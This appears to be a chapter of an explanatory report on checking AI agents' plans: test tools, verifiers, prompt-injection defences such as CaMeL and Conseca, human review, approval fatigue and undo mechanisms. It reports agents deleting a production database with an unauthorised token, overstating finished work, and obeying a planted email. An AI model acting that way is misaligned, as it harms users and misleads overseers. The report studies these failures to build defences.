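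Suppose a request requires an agent to approve an invoice, send it, check the stock and close the order. The agent must approve the invoice before sending it, and close the order only after sending the invoice and checking the stock. Of the 24 possible sequences, three obey these rules. A conventional test that expected one of the three would wrongly reject the other two, whereas PDoctor accepts them all. Huo and colleagues note that agents are hard to test partly because a request can have several acceptable answers. PDoctor solves this problem only for requests that consist of rules like these.

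When an agent fails, PDoctor can reword the request without changing its meaning, by replacing words, tasks or whole sentences, and run it again. If the agent then succeeds, the original wording probably contributed to the failure. A harder version of the test adds time limits and durations, and changes the constraints during the run in response to what the tools return.

Ji and colleagues ran PDoctor on three agent frameworks, each with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found thousands of wrong plans at what they call moderate cost. They also used it to look for the upper limit of what each agent could plan. Both models are several generations old, so the number of errors is weak evidence about current agents, but the method would work just as well on them.

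PDoctor would probably have missed both of the incidents described above. Yue's request suits it in one respect, because "delete only after I approve" is a rule about order. But her instruction seems to have disappeared only because the context was so full, and Ji and colleagues deliberately avoided overlong or confusing requests so that they could test planning alone. To catch this failure, the mock mail tool would have to return thousands of messages. The PocketOS agent did something no one had requested, using a token it hadn't been given for the job. PDoctor provides one mock tool per requested task, so an agent has no way to make that mistake in the test. The test also omits choices like the one between two Bobs, because its requests are meant to be unambiguous.

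Later tools test for more of these failures. Huo and colleagues (2026) mention ToolFuzz, which gives an agent's tools unusual inputs, and ChainFuzzer, which tests workflows that combine several tools. ReliabilityBench makes parts of the surrounding infrastructure fail while an agent is working. There is still no common list of faults to test for, and most agent frameworks give developers no easy way to cause a fault on purpose. Developers can watch each step of a run in monitoring software, but they rarely turn what they see into automatic tests.

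An agent's own assessment of its work can't replace an outside check. Jarmak reports 1,750 runs of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted finished work in every one of its runs, but an independent test found that it had solved the task in 44% of them.

Developers also seem to do little testing for the kinds of failure that hurt Yue and PocketOS. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests dealt with security, performance, privacy or behaviour when something breaks, and most of those were about security. Any test of whether an agent keeps an instruction when its context fills up, or whether a user can stop it halfway through a job, would have to be among the few others.

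## Can software check a plan before it runs?

Developers rarely test for the failures that hurt Yue and PocketOS, but software can check each new plan, or each action in it, just before the harness carries it out. These checks are good at enforcing written rules, such as "delete nothing during this task". They are much worse at judging whether a plan will do what the user meant, because the plan often doesn't contain the evidence needed to tell.

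### Six kinds of check

A verifier can use only the information that exists when it runs. The table applies six common kinds to the errand of booking the hotel that Bob recommended:

| Kind of check | How it works | What it can establish before the booking | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | The model rereads its plan and revises it | Visible slips, such as a departure date before the arrival date | Anything it misunderstood the first time |
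| Second model as judge | Another model examines the plan, or picks the best of several | Similar slips, including some that the first model overlooked | Facts missing from the text that both models read |
| Agreement among samples | The model answers several times and the majority wins | Whether it reads the dates the same way each time | A mistake it makes every time |
| Formal solver | A program tests the plan against an exact description of the actions and the goal | Whether the steps fit together and reach the stated goal | Errors in the description |
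| Rules on tool calls | Ordinary code allows or refuses each call | Whether the site is on a list and the price is under a limit | A permitted booking for the wrong week |
| Trial run in a copy | The harness carries out the action on a duplicate and inspects the result | What the action does to the duplicate | Differences between the duplicate and the real service |

Self-critique, judges and sampling rely on a model's assessment of the plan, while solvers, rules and trial runs check the plan independently of that assessment. Somebody still has to write the description for the solver, write the rules, or decide what counts as a good result in a trial run.

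### Judging your own plan

Planning puzzles are useful for comparing self-assessment with outside checks because a program can verify with certainty whether a plan is valid. Researchers usually write these puzzles in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). One file lists the possible actions, with the conditions each requires and the changes it makes, and another gives the starting state and the goal. In Blocksworld, a popular puzzle, the planner must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time.

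*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model, on 102 Blocksworld problems. In the direct set-up, the model wrote a complete plan and a separate program validated it. If the plan was invalid, the model tried again without being told why. In the step-by-step set-up, the model chose one action at a time in a simulator, received the new block positions after each action, and could reset the puzzle at any time. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, attempted the same problems. Each approach had 180 seconds per problem.

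| Approach | Problems solved | Share | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 87 | 85.3% | None |
| Model asked directly | 65 | 63.7% | 44,705 |
| Model with step feedback | 68 | 66.7% | 254,796 |

Step feedback solved three more problems but used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Each approach had only one run per problem, so the three extra solutions could easily be luck.

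The simulator reported whether an action was allowed and what the blocks looked like afterwards, but not whether the model was getting closer to the goal. On six problems the model concluded that no solution existed and stopped before its time ran out, although it solved four of them when asked directly.

Göbel and colleagues conclude that agents gain most from signals from outside the model. A failing test shows a coding agent that something is wrong even if the agent has judged its code correct, whereas the Blocksworld agent had to judge its own progress. They also cite Stechly and colleagues, who found that repeated prompting helped on planning tasks mainly because an outside verifier could pick out a good attempt. The model's critiques contributed little, and further rounds of critique made the plans worse.

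The Blocksworld experiment supports this conclusion less directly than it seems. The simulator's reports were also outside information, and a separate program validated complete plans in both set-ups. The agent lacked a measure of progress. Göbel and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal, but they didn't test one. Their clearest result is that a plain verdict of "valid" or "invalid", followed by a fresh attempt, did nearly as well as watching every move and cost much less.

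Stronger models are far better at these puzzles. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools and a standard program validated every plan. The researchers also replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner but removes clues that a language model might use. The figures below come from the paper's updated version, which includes a model from 2026:

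| Planner | Solved with normal names | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

These results contradict the older view that language models can't plan. Memory may account for some of Gemini's success, since its reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains despite the scrambled names. But in the other four, it did nearly as well with scrambled names as with normal ones.

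An outside check is still worth having because Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and a language model can present an invalid plan as finished, which a sound conventional planner never does. Corrêa and colleagues note that conventional planners typically need only seconds on one processor core, while language models need large clusters of graphics chips.

A coding experiment shows how much a good outside check could help. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) ran the model MiniMax-M2.7 on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and it fixed 75.5% of them in a single attempt. With three attempts per bug and a perfect judge to choose among them, the figure would have been 82.2%. When MiniMax itself chose, it was 75.9%, at 3.5 times the cost. The model had often produced a correct fix but couldn't reliably identify it.

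Personal errands rarely come with a perfect verifier. To check the hotel booking formally, somebody would have to describe in PDDL what each tool does and what counts as success. If that description named the wrong Bob's email as the source, the solver would accept a plan that satisfied the description but booked the wrong hotel.

### The price of checking everything

An imperfect verifier can still prevent many errors, but it also raises false alarms and takes time. Suppose that a task needs 20 actions and each is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is

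1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

In a 20-action task where 2% of actions are wrong, a verifier that catches 80% of the wrong actions leaves only 0.4% of actions wrong, assuming the agent corrects whatever is caught. The chance of an error in the task falls to 1 − 0.996²⁰, or about 8%. If the verifier also flags 5% of correct actions, it raises about one false alarm per task (20 × 0.98 × 0.05). It catches a real error only about once in three tasks, so about three quarters of its alarms are false. At three seconds per check, it adds a minute to the task, which is more time than the median Claude Code turn takes.

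The cost depends heavily on what the verifier examines. The table compares some options, with the same 80% and 5% rates throughout:

| What the verifier examines | Chance of an error remaining | False alarms per task | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 0 | 0 s |
| Each of the 20 actions | 8% | 1 | 60 s |
| Only the 4 actions that change something, each by itself | 29% | 0.2 | 12 s |
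| The whole plan, once | 7% | 0.03 | 3 s |

Checking only the four actions that change something catches surprisingly few errors, because most errors happen earlier. To catch a misread date, the verifier has to compare the calendar event with the email the date came from.

A single check of the whole plan looks best, but the estimate in the last row is optimistic because judging 20 actions together is harder than judging one and would probably take longer than three seconds. Also, an agent that chooses its actions one at a time has no whole plan to check.

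These figures are based on the assumption that the verifier is equally likely to catch any error. A verifier with the same blind spots as the agent could catch 80% of errors overall and still miss the same misreading of "Thursday" every week.

### Checking only the steps that matter

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, measured the cost of verifiers and built a system that uses them sparingly. The researchers, from Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, compared five kinds:

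- The model criticises and revises its own answer.
- A larger model criticises the answer.
- The model answers several times and the majority wins.
- A judge compares answers from different models.
- The models debate before a judge decides.

In the worst case, checking a single answer with one verifier multiplied the running time by 28.9 and the cost by 53.2. More expensive verifiers weren't reliably better, and some checks lowered accuracy by introducing conflicting judgements.

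Sherlock starts with a planner model, which splits a request into subtasks and arranges them in a graph, so that the output of one feeds into others. Ro and colleagues call this graph a workflow, but the model draws it up after the request arrives, so it's a plan made on the fly. To find out which steps most need a verifier, they used fault injection, which means breaking things on purpose:

1. They ran the whole plan normally and recorded the final answer, y. They turned off the model's random choice of words, so that it wouldn't blur the comparison.
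2. They damaged one step, n, by changing its instructions, removing some of its context, or replacing its output with a faulty one. An earlier study of failures in multi-agent systems supplied realistic proportions for the three kinds of damage.
3. They ran the later steps again, which gave a new final answer, y′.
4. They measured how much the accuracy of the answer had changed, Δ(y, y′), and averaged this over the faults.

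The result is a vulnerability score for each step:

vulnerability(n) = E[Δ(y, y′)],

where E stands for the average over the injected faults. The researchers repeated this on more than 100 graphs and collected over 15,000 recorded runs.

Faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step came second, because a misreading there can spread through everything that follows. Faults in the middle did less damage, because later steps could often correct them. Among the middle steps, those that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable. Sherlock therefore puts its first verifier on the last step, its second on the first step, and any others on the middle steps with the most inputs.

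A small trained model then picks the kind of verifier for each chosen step. It favours the one with the highest P − λC, where P is the expected gain in accuracy, C is the extra cost, and λ is the weight the user gives to that cost.

Sherlock also starts the next steps without waiting for the verifier to finish checking the current one. It keeps this later work if the verifier leaves the answer more or less unchanged. If the verifier changes the answer substantially, Sherlock rolls back, which means it discards the later work and continues from the corrected answer. For code and maths, simple text comparisons couldn't show whether two answers were equivalent, so Sherlock always rolls back after a revision.

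Running later steps before the verifier finishes is worthwhile because most verifiers leave most answers unchanged. On instruction-following, coding and maths tasks, they commonly left more than 60% to 80% of answers unchanged. If a verifier leaves an answer unchanged with probability m, and the steps run in the meantime cost C, the expected waste is (1 − m)C. For example, if m is 70% and those steps cost ten cents, the expected waste is three cents.

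Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% across three benchmarks compared with no verification. Running ahead instead of waiting for each verifier cut the average time to a fully verified answer by 48.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, by 30.6% on a maths benchmark and by 21.9% on one of general instructions. Verification also cost 26.0% less than with an earlier method that searches for a good arrangement of steps and checks.

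The model being checked was Llama 3.1 8B, which is much weaker than the models in current agents. A weak model makes more errors for a verifier to find, so a stronger one might gain less than 18.3%. The tests also covered only reasoning, maths and code, where a rollback just discards text. If an agent ran ahead of its verifier while booking a hotel, it might pay for the room before the check was finished. It could still search and read ahead safely if the harness made it wait for the verifier before the first action that changes something.

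Zou and colleagues also found that a few well-placed checks could be enough. In a preliminary experiment, MiniMax-M2.7 proposed five possible actions at certain steps and then judged which one to carry out:

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Bugs fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39× |
| Closing phase only | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29× |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32× |

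Checking only the 4% of steps in the closing phase worked better than checking every fifth step, which agrees with Sherlock's finding about the end of a plan. But each of the three checking methods was run only once, and the differences between them are about as large as the ordinary variation between runs. The costs also exclude the separate model that assigned steps to phases. The evidence is much stronger that checking every step more than doubled the cost for little or no benefit.

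Zou and colleagues then trained a small model, SWE-Verifier, to decide when a check is worthwhile. It scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent suggests alternatives and SWE-Verifier picks the best. Over repeated runs, this raised MiniMax's success rate from 75.5% to 77.2%, while checking 3.4% of steps and adding 9% to the cost. The gain is small compared with the variation between runs, but a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved by almost as much. An untrained version of the verifier reached 76.9% with MiniMax at 1.20 times the cost, so the training mostly reduced cost.

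A check can also disturb the work it is meant to improve. In another version, MiniMax was told in its prompt that a verifier would choose among its actions, and was asked for varied suggestions. Its success rate fell to about 70%. The agent's runs differed most from normal at the point where it usually stops exploring the code and starts fixing it. Zou and colleagues suspect that having to produce alternatives got in the way.

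### Rules written before the agent reads anything

If a rule on tool calls is written as ordinary code, nothing in an email can change its result. Writing rules that suit each new request is difficult. CaMeL and Conseca generate restrictions from the user's prompt before the agent reads any untrusted text.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, divides the work between two models and an interpreter, which is a program that carries out other programs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

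1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but no emails or documents, and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the program. Whenever the plan needs something from an untrusted text, a "quarantined" model with no tools extracts it, for example the dates in Bob's email.
3. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may see it.
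4. Before each tool call, a short function written in advance examines the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

An email can still alter a value, such as a date, but the labels limit what the altered value can do. For instance, one function refuses to change a password unless the new password came from the user. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and attacks, while performing comparably on the tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that these checks complement sandboxing, which might allow or forbid all email but can't distinguish a proper message from an improper one.

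These restrictions can also stop harmless work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49 of them. In 17 tasks, both CaMeL and the researchers' extended version blocked the plan. In another 22, both allowed the plan, but it didn't do what the user had asked. A stronger model would probably write better plans, but they would still have to satisfy the same rules.

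Conseca, described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), lets the agent choose its actions but restricts them with a policy written for each task. A model reads the user's request, the tool descriptions and some trusted facts, such as the user's name and folder names, then writes the policy with a reason for each rule. Ordinary code checks every proposed action against the policy. If the code rejects an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

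In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to go through her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy forbids deleting any email. It allows the agent to send messages only from Alice to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line.

Even this short policy is too strict in one way and too loose in another. If a colleague reports a broken server under the subject "Server down", the agent can't reply under the same subject. But it could send an urgent reply to the wrong colleague, because the rule accepts any address at the company. The model's stated reason for the rule was narrower and limited recipients to people on Alice's list of work addresses. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts or other software to catch mismatches between a rule and its reason.

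Conseca's developers tested it on 20 tasks of their own, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with one that forbade all changes. Conseca's refusals sometimes left the agent stuck, for example when it tried to create an empty file before writing to it and the policy disallowed that step as unnecessary.

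In return, Conseca stopped some inappropriate actions that the looser policy allowed. The researchers planted an email asking for all messages about urgent security problems to be forwarded to an employee. The agent without a policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The result is promising, but the test was small, and writing each policy can add several seconds to a task.

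Both systems have to predict what a task will need, a problem that Geambasu and colleagues illustrate with Bob's Google Drive document. Predicting this is even harder for a request such as "do what my manager's email asks". A strict policy would block what the manager wants, and a loose one would have to allow almost anything. Conseca also judges each action by itself, so a policy that permits an email doesn't limit the number of emails.

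CaMeL's functions check a call only when the program reaches it, so a plan may do a lot of work before the interpreter refuses the last step. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of every path the run could take, and a model checker (a program that explores all of those paths) tests them against rules in temporal logic, which can express what must happen before or after what. Summer Yue's condition that her agent delete nothing without approval could look like this:

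AG(delete ⇒ approved)

AG means "on every path, at every point", so the rule fails if any path contains a deletion without an earlier approval. The model checker then returns that path, and the privileged model uses it to repair the plan. Yue's agent chose its commands as it went, so the checker would have had no complete program to examine.

This kind of check suits rules about the order of events. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty plans for an agent that handles security alerts, including one that cut a computer off from the network without approval and one that opened a ticket and never closed it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The comparison favours CaMeLoT because the researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

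CaMeLoT could check 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies in advance. The other six depend on facts that exist only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file at that moment. When CaMeLoT can't determine whether a value is safe, it treats it as unsafe, so it can reject harmless plans. In one of the paper's examples, a plan looks up Bob's address in a discussion channel and sends him a meeting time. CaMeLoT rejects the plan because the address came from text that other people wrote.

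A plan can also obey the rules and still be wrong, as the 22 permitted but unsuccessful tasks show. CaMeLoT has an optional stage in which a model turns the user's request into further rules, such as "check the transactions before changing the password". These rules can catch a plan that leaves out a step the user asked for. But a model that misunderstands the request when writing the plan may misunderstand it the same way when writing the rules.

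### Trying an action on a copy

Some results are impossible to predict by reading a plan. Chen and colleagues note that a model can often guess the result of comparing two files from what it has already read, but the scores from training a machine-learning model appear only when somebody runs the training. A trial run in an isolated copy gives the real result without changing the original.

Their system, AOSPEC, does this for speed, but a harness could use the same operations to check an action. It would take a snapshot of the files, make a copy, and run the command in the copy. If the result looked right, it would replace the original with the copy. Otherwise, it would delete the copy. The copies share unchanged files, so the harness doesn't need to duplicate a whole disk each time.

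As with AOSPEC, the trial's result would count only if the action and the original files had not changed since the trial. If a trial deletes 40 old files and somebody saves another file to the folder before the real run, the same command might delete 41. AOSPEC gives each state of the file system a version number, so it can detect this kind of change immediately.

Testing a plan on copied files wouldn't help with a hotel booking, or with a command that deletes a disk at a hosting company, because those actions affect systems outside the copy.

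The calendar errand suits a trial better, because a harness could copy the user's calendar, add the two meetings to the copy and check for duplicate events and double bookings. It would have to stop the trial from sending real invitations and, before writing to the real calendar, check that nobody had changed it in the meantime. But the trial would not catch a meeting that the agent had put on the wrong Thursday if that afternoon happened to be free.

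## Can people review plans, and can mistakes be undone?

Human review can catch mistakes that software can't detect. The user might notice at a glance, for example, that a meeting is on the wrong Thursday. But review works only if the user sees the relevant facts and is still paying attention when the mistake comes up. The alternative is to let the agent act without review and ensure that its mistakes are easy to undo.

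### What a reviewer can see

People review agents in four main ways, shown here for the errand of booking Bob's hotel:

| Form of review | What the user sees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A request to book a certain listing for certain dates | The user approves out of habit, or can't tell which email the dates came from |
| Approving a written plan | "Find Bob's email, extract the details, book" | Anything that depends on what the email says |
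| Editing the plan with the agent | The same list, then the result of each step | The user overlooks an error in a result |
| Watching, ready to interrupt | A running log of actions | The booking goes through before the user reacts |

Products often combine several forms of human oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes Magentic-UI, a browser agent whose users can edit the plan before it starts, take over the browser at any point, and approve important actions such as a payment.

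A written plan shows which services the agent intends to use and in what order, so a reviewer can spot a missing step. Someone who reads the hotel plan could insist on seeing the listing before the agent pays. But they can't check the dates or the sender, because the agent hasn't opened the email yet. They also can't be sure the agent will follow the plan, since agents often depart from their stated plans.

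A request to approve a single action comes later, so it can include the actual listing and dates, though many such requests show only a technical command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

Even a running log of an agent's actions can mislead users. In preliminary research for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the agent's most frequent error was describing one action and carrying out another. Participants also overlooked early mistakes because the agent kept going and they expected it to correct itself.

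### Do people notice a faulty plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used a simulated assistant, built on GPT-3.5-turbo, for six errands. The assistant's plans were sound for three errands and faulty for the other three. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the actions one at a time during the run, do both, or do neither.

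Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each faulty plan, and between 81% and 97% trusted each sound one. Their trust therefore revealed almost nothing about whether a plan was good. The next table shows how often each group's errands ended correctly:

| Errand | Original plan | No involvement | Edit plan | Correct actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
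| Pay a credit card | Faulty | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

The currency plan put two exchanges into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it left out one exchange. Few participants fixed the plan, although a tutorial had explained this format. The alarm plan was sound, but editing made it worse.

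For the trip, the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could correct its actions succeeded more often, and a wrong itinerary is probably easier to recognise than a flaw in a list of future steps. But more than three quarters of these participants still got the wrong trip. Across all six errands, the groups' success rates didn't differ reliably, and taking part in both stages was more mentally demanding.

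A current model would make fewer faulty plans than GPT-3.5, but the remaining faults might be harder to spot. The participants were also doing tasks that researchers had assigned, and people may read plans more carefully when their own money is involved.

Users of Claude Code seem to scrutinise plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to approve a single action. The figures don't show whether they reject the right plans, and some users may have changed their minds. But plans involve decisions that users mostly make themselves anyway. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, in about 400,000 sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

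Reviewing a plan only once, before the agent has found anything, may also be too early. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents a research assistant that lets the user and the agent take turns planning and working. The agent proposes steps in a document, and users can edit them, take on some steps themselves, correct each result, and change the rest of the plan in response. In the hotel errand, this would let the user check Bob's email before the agent went on to the booking.

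Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa on questions from their own projects and compared it with a chat window connected to the same underlying agent. Their median rating for ease of steering was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness didn't differ reliably. With Cocoa, participants edited 28 of the 86 completed steps and spent 34% of their time just inspecting output, compared with 54% with chat.

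Seven of the lab participants then used Cocoa for a week and kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab, mainly strategic decisions and close reading. People felt more in control, but the experiment didn't show that they made fewer mistakes, because nobody planted faulty plans to see whether users would catch them. A bad list of papers is also easy to undo, since the user can delete it and search again.

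Checking the finished work isn't a reliable substitute for reviewing the plan. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes had hidden defects. They were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed them.

### What constant approval does to attention

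In Anthropic's February 2026 study, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

One reading is that people review less as they grow comfortable or tired of clicking. The Decoder emphasised that experienced users grant the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. Data from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, could support this. Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

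Anthropic prefers another reading, in which experienced users switch from approving every step to monitoring the agent. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. This gives the reading some support, because a user is unlikely to do either without following the work. Anthropic also points out that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

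The figures fit both readings because they don't show whether a user who let a turn finish was watching it. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder work. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may reflect people adjusting their settings. Monitoring also works better for programming, where a user can often reverse a bad edit, than for payments, where a user might interrupt only after the agent has paid for the hotel.

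Evidence from later in 2026 shows that frequent requests do make people less attentive, an effect known as approval fatigue. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

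The classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had stopped. Requiring these testers' approval as well would therefore have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own feature before making it the default for most subscribers. The study still gives strong evidence that a long series of approval requests is a poor safeguard.

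Review worked better in a smaller study of everyday errands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. A second saw only the requests a model passed on. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

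| | Approve every action | A model selects | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers because they saw only a few requests, written in plain language, and had nothing else to do. The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

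It was easier to find doubtful actions than to get people to refuse them. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the second group, and people approved them 46% of the time. Some approvals were probably sensible, such as those from the 30 of 34 people in the first group who let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Advance rules helped little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decisions for later. Most of the unrequested actions taken in that group went ahead because somebody approved them.

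Yan's study was small and involved no real money or accounts, and Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. Its results may be weak evidence of how someone would guard their own bank account.

### Making mistakes cheap to undo

If people approve nearly everything, it may be better to ask less often and make more actions reversible. Claude Code already does this to some extent. In its automatic mode, it lets the agent edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier, because the user can review those edits through version control, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. A personal agent could use similar measures:

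| Measure | What it does | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent prepares a message and the user sends it | An error the user doesn't notice before sending |
| Delay | The service holds an email or a deletion for a while | An error nobody notices in time |
| Snapshot or backup | The user restores files or a calendar to an earlier state | Effects on other people and other services |
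| Spending limit | The service refuses payments above a set amount | A wrong booking below the limit |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context and the world outside it, and undoing an action involves both. If an agent creates a calendar event on the wrong date and the harness removes the date only from the context, the event stays in the calendar. If the harness deletes only the event, the agent may create it again from the date still in its context. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns both the context and the outside world to an earlier checkpoint and keeps a record of the failed attempt for the agent to use on its next try.

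An agent can't restore an outside service such as Airbnb to an earlier checkpoint, so it needs a compensating action, such as a cancellation or a refund. The idea comes from the saga, a 1987 design for long database operations. Each step in a saga has a matching step that offsets it, so if the third step fails, the system compensates for the second and then the first. In a related approach, *POLAR* (2026) works out how to reverse an action before the agent takes it, so that a reviewer can inspect the reversal plan before giving approval.

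A compensating action may restore only part of what the user had. Cancelling a non-refundable booking frees the room but doesn't return the money, and a second email can't make someone forget the first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this kind of rollback works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds.

Recovery can also cause errors. If the connection drops during a booking, the agent may not be able to tell whether the booking went through. Trying again could book twice, so the agent should first check with the service. An agent rewound to a point before a payment may also pay twice, because its restored context no longer shows the payment. One remedy is to keep a log of irreversible actions that the rewind doesn't erase.

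Few agents can recover in these ways. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability it found. Rollback that reverses an outside effect, such as a payment or a deletion, was even rarer.

### How much harm comes from the 0.8%

Claude judged only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's study to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is reassuring about most calls, but those few may still account for much of the harm. Suppose that a share q of actions is irreversible, that all actions are equally likely to be wrong, and that an irreversible error costs L times as much as a reversible one. Irreversible actions then cause this share of the total harm:

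qL / (qL + 1 − q).

With q at 0.8%, the share is about 45% if an irreversible error does 100 times as much harm as a reversible one, and 89% if it does 1,000 times as much. These ratios are invented, but they don't seem extreme for a payment to a stranger compared with a search that the agent has to repeat.

The share of *tasks* that include an irreversible action is probably much higher than 0.8%, because Anthropic sampled individual calls. To book a hotel, an agent might search the inbox, open Bob's email, look up the listing and make the booking. Only one of those four calls is irreversible, but every task of this kind includes such a call. Longer tasks also carry more weight in the sample, since a programming job with 200 file edits counts 200 times and the hotel booking counts four.

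Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, which is another reason to doubt that the figure applies to personal agents. But coding alone can't explain the low figure. Even if every irreversible call came from other fields, only about 1.6% of the calls in those fields would be irreversible. Many of those calls came from business uses such as customer service and sales, and Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones. A separate count for agents that book, buy and send messages for individuals would be more informative.

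### Which actions deserve a stop

An agent should be free to search, read and draft within the access its user has given it, and to make changes that the user can easily reverse. It should stop and ask before it pays, sends, publishes, shares private information or permanently deletes anything, unless the user has already approved that exact action. The request should show the actual details and where they came from, such as the listing, the dates, the price and Bob's full address. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, also suggests telling the user whether he could recover from the action.

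A stop is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer notices, L is the loss that would remain after any attempt to undo it, and c is the cost of interrupting the user. For a non-refundable $400 booking with a 2% chance of error and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, the stop saves $4.80 on average. If fatigue reduces the reviewer's catch rate to 5%, it saves 40 cents. A stop before archiving an email saves almost nothing and uses up attention that the booking needs.

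The rule fails if nobody classifies the action correctly before it runs. A label on a tool may be wrong, and it can't describe every use of the tool. The same "delete" command may move a file to a recoverable trash folder in one service and destroy it in another. Relying on the agent's judgement is no safer. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment.

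Separate classifiers make mistakes too. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the company's coding agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It also receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which keeps planted instructions away from it but means it can't check a booking against Bob's email.

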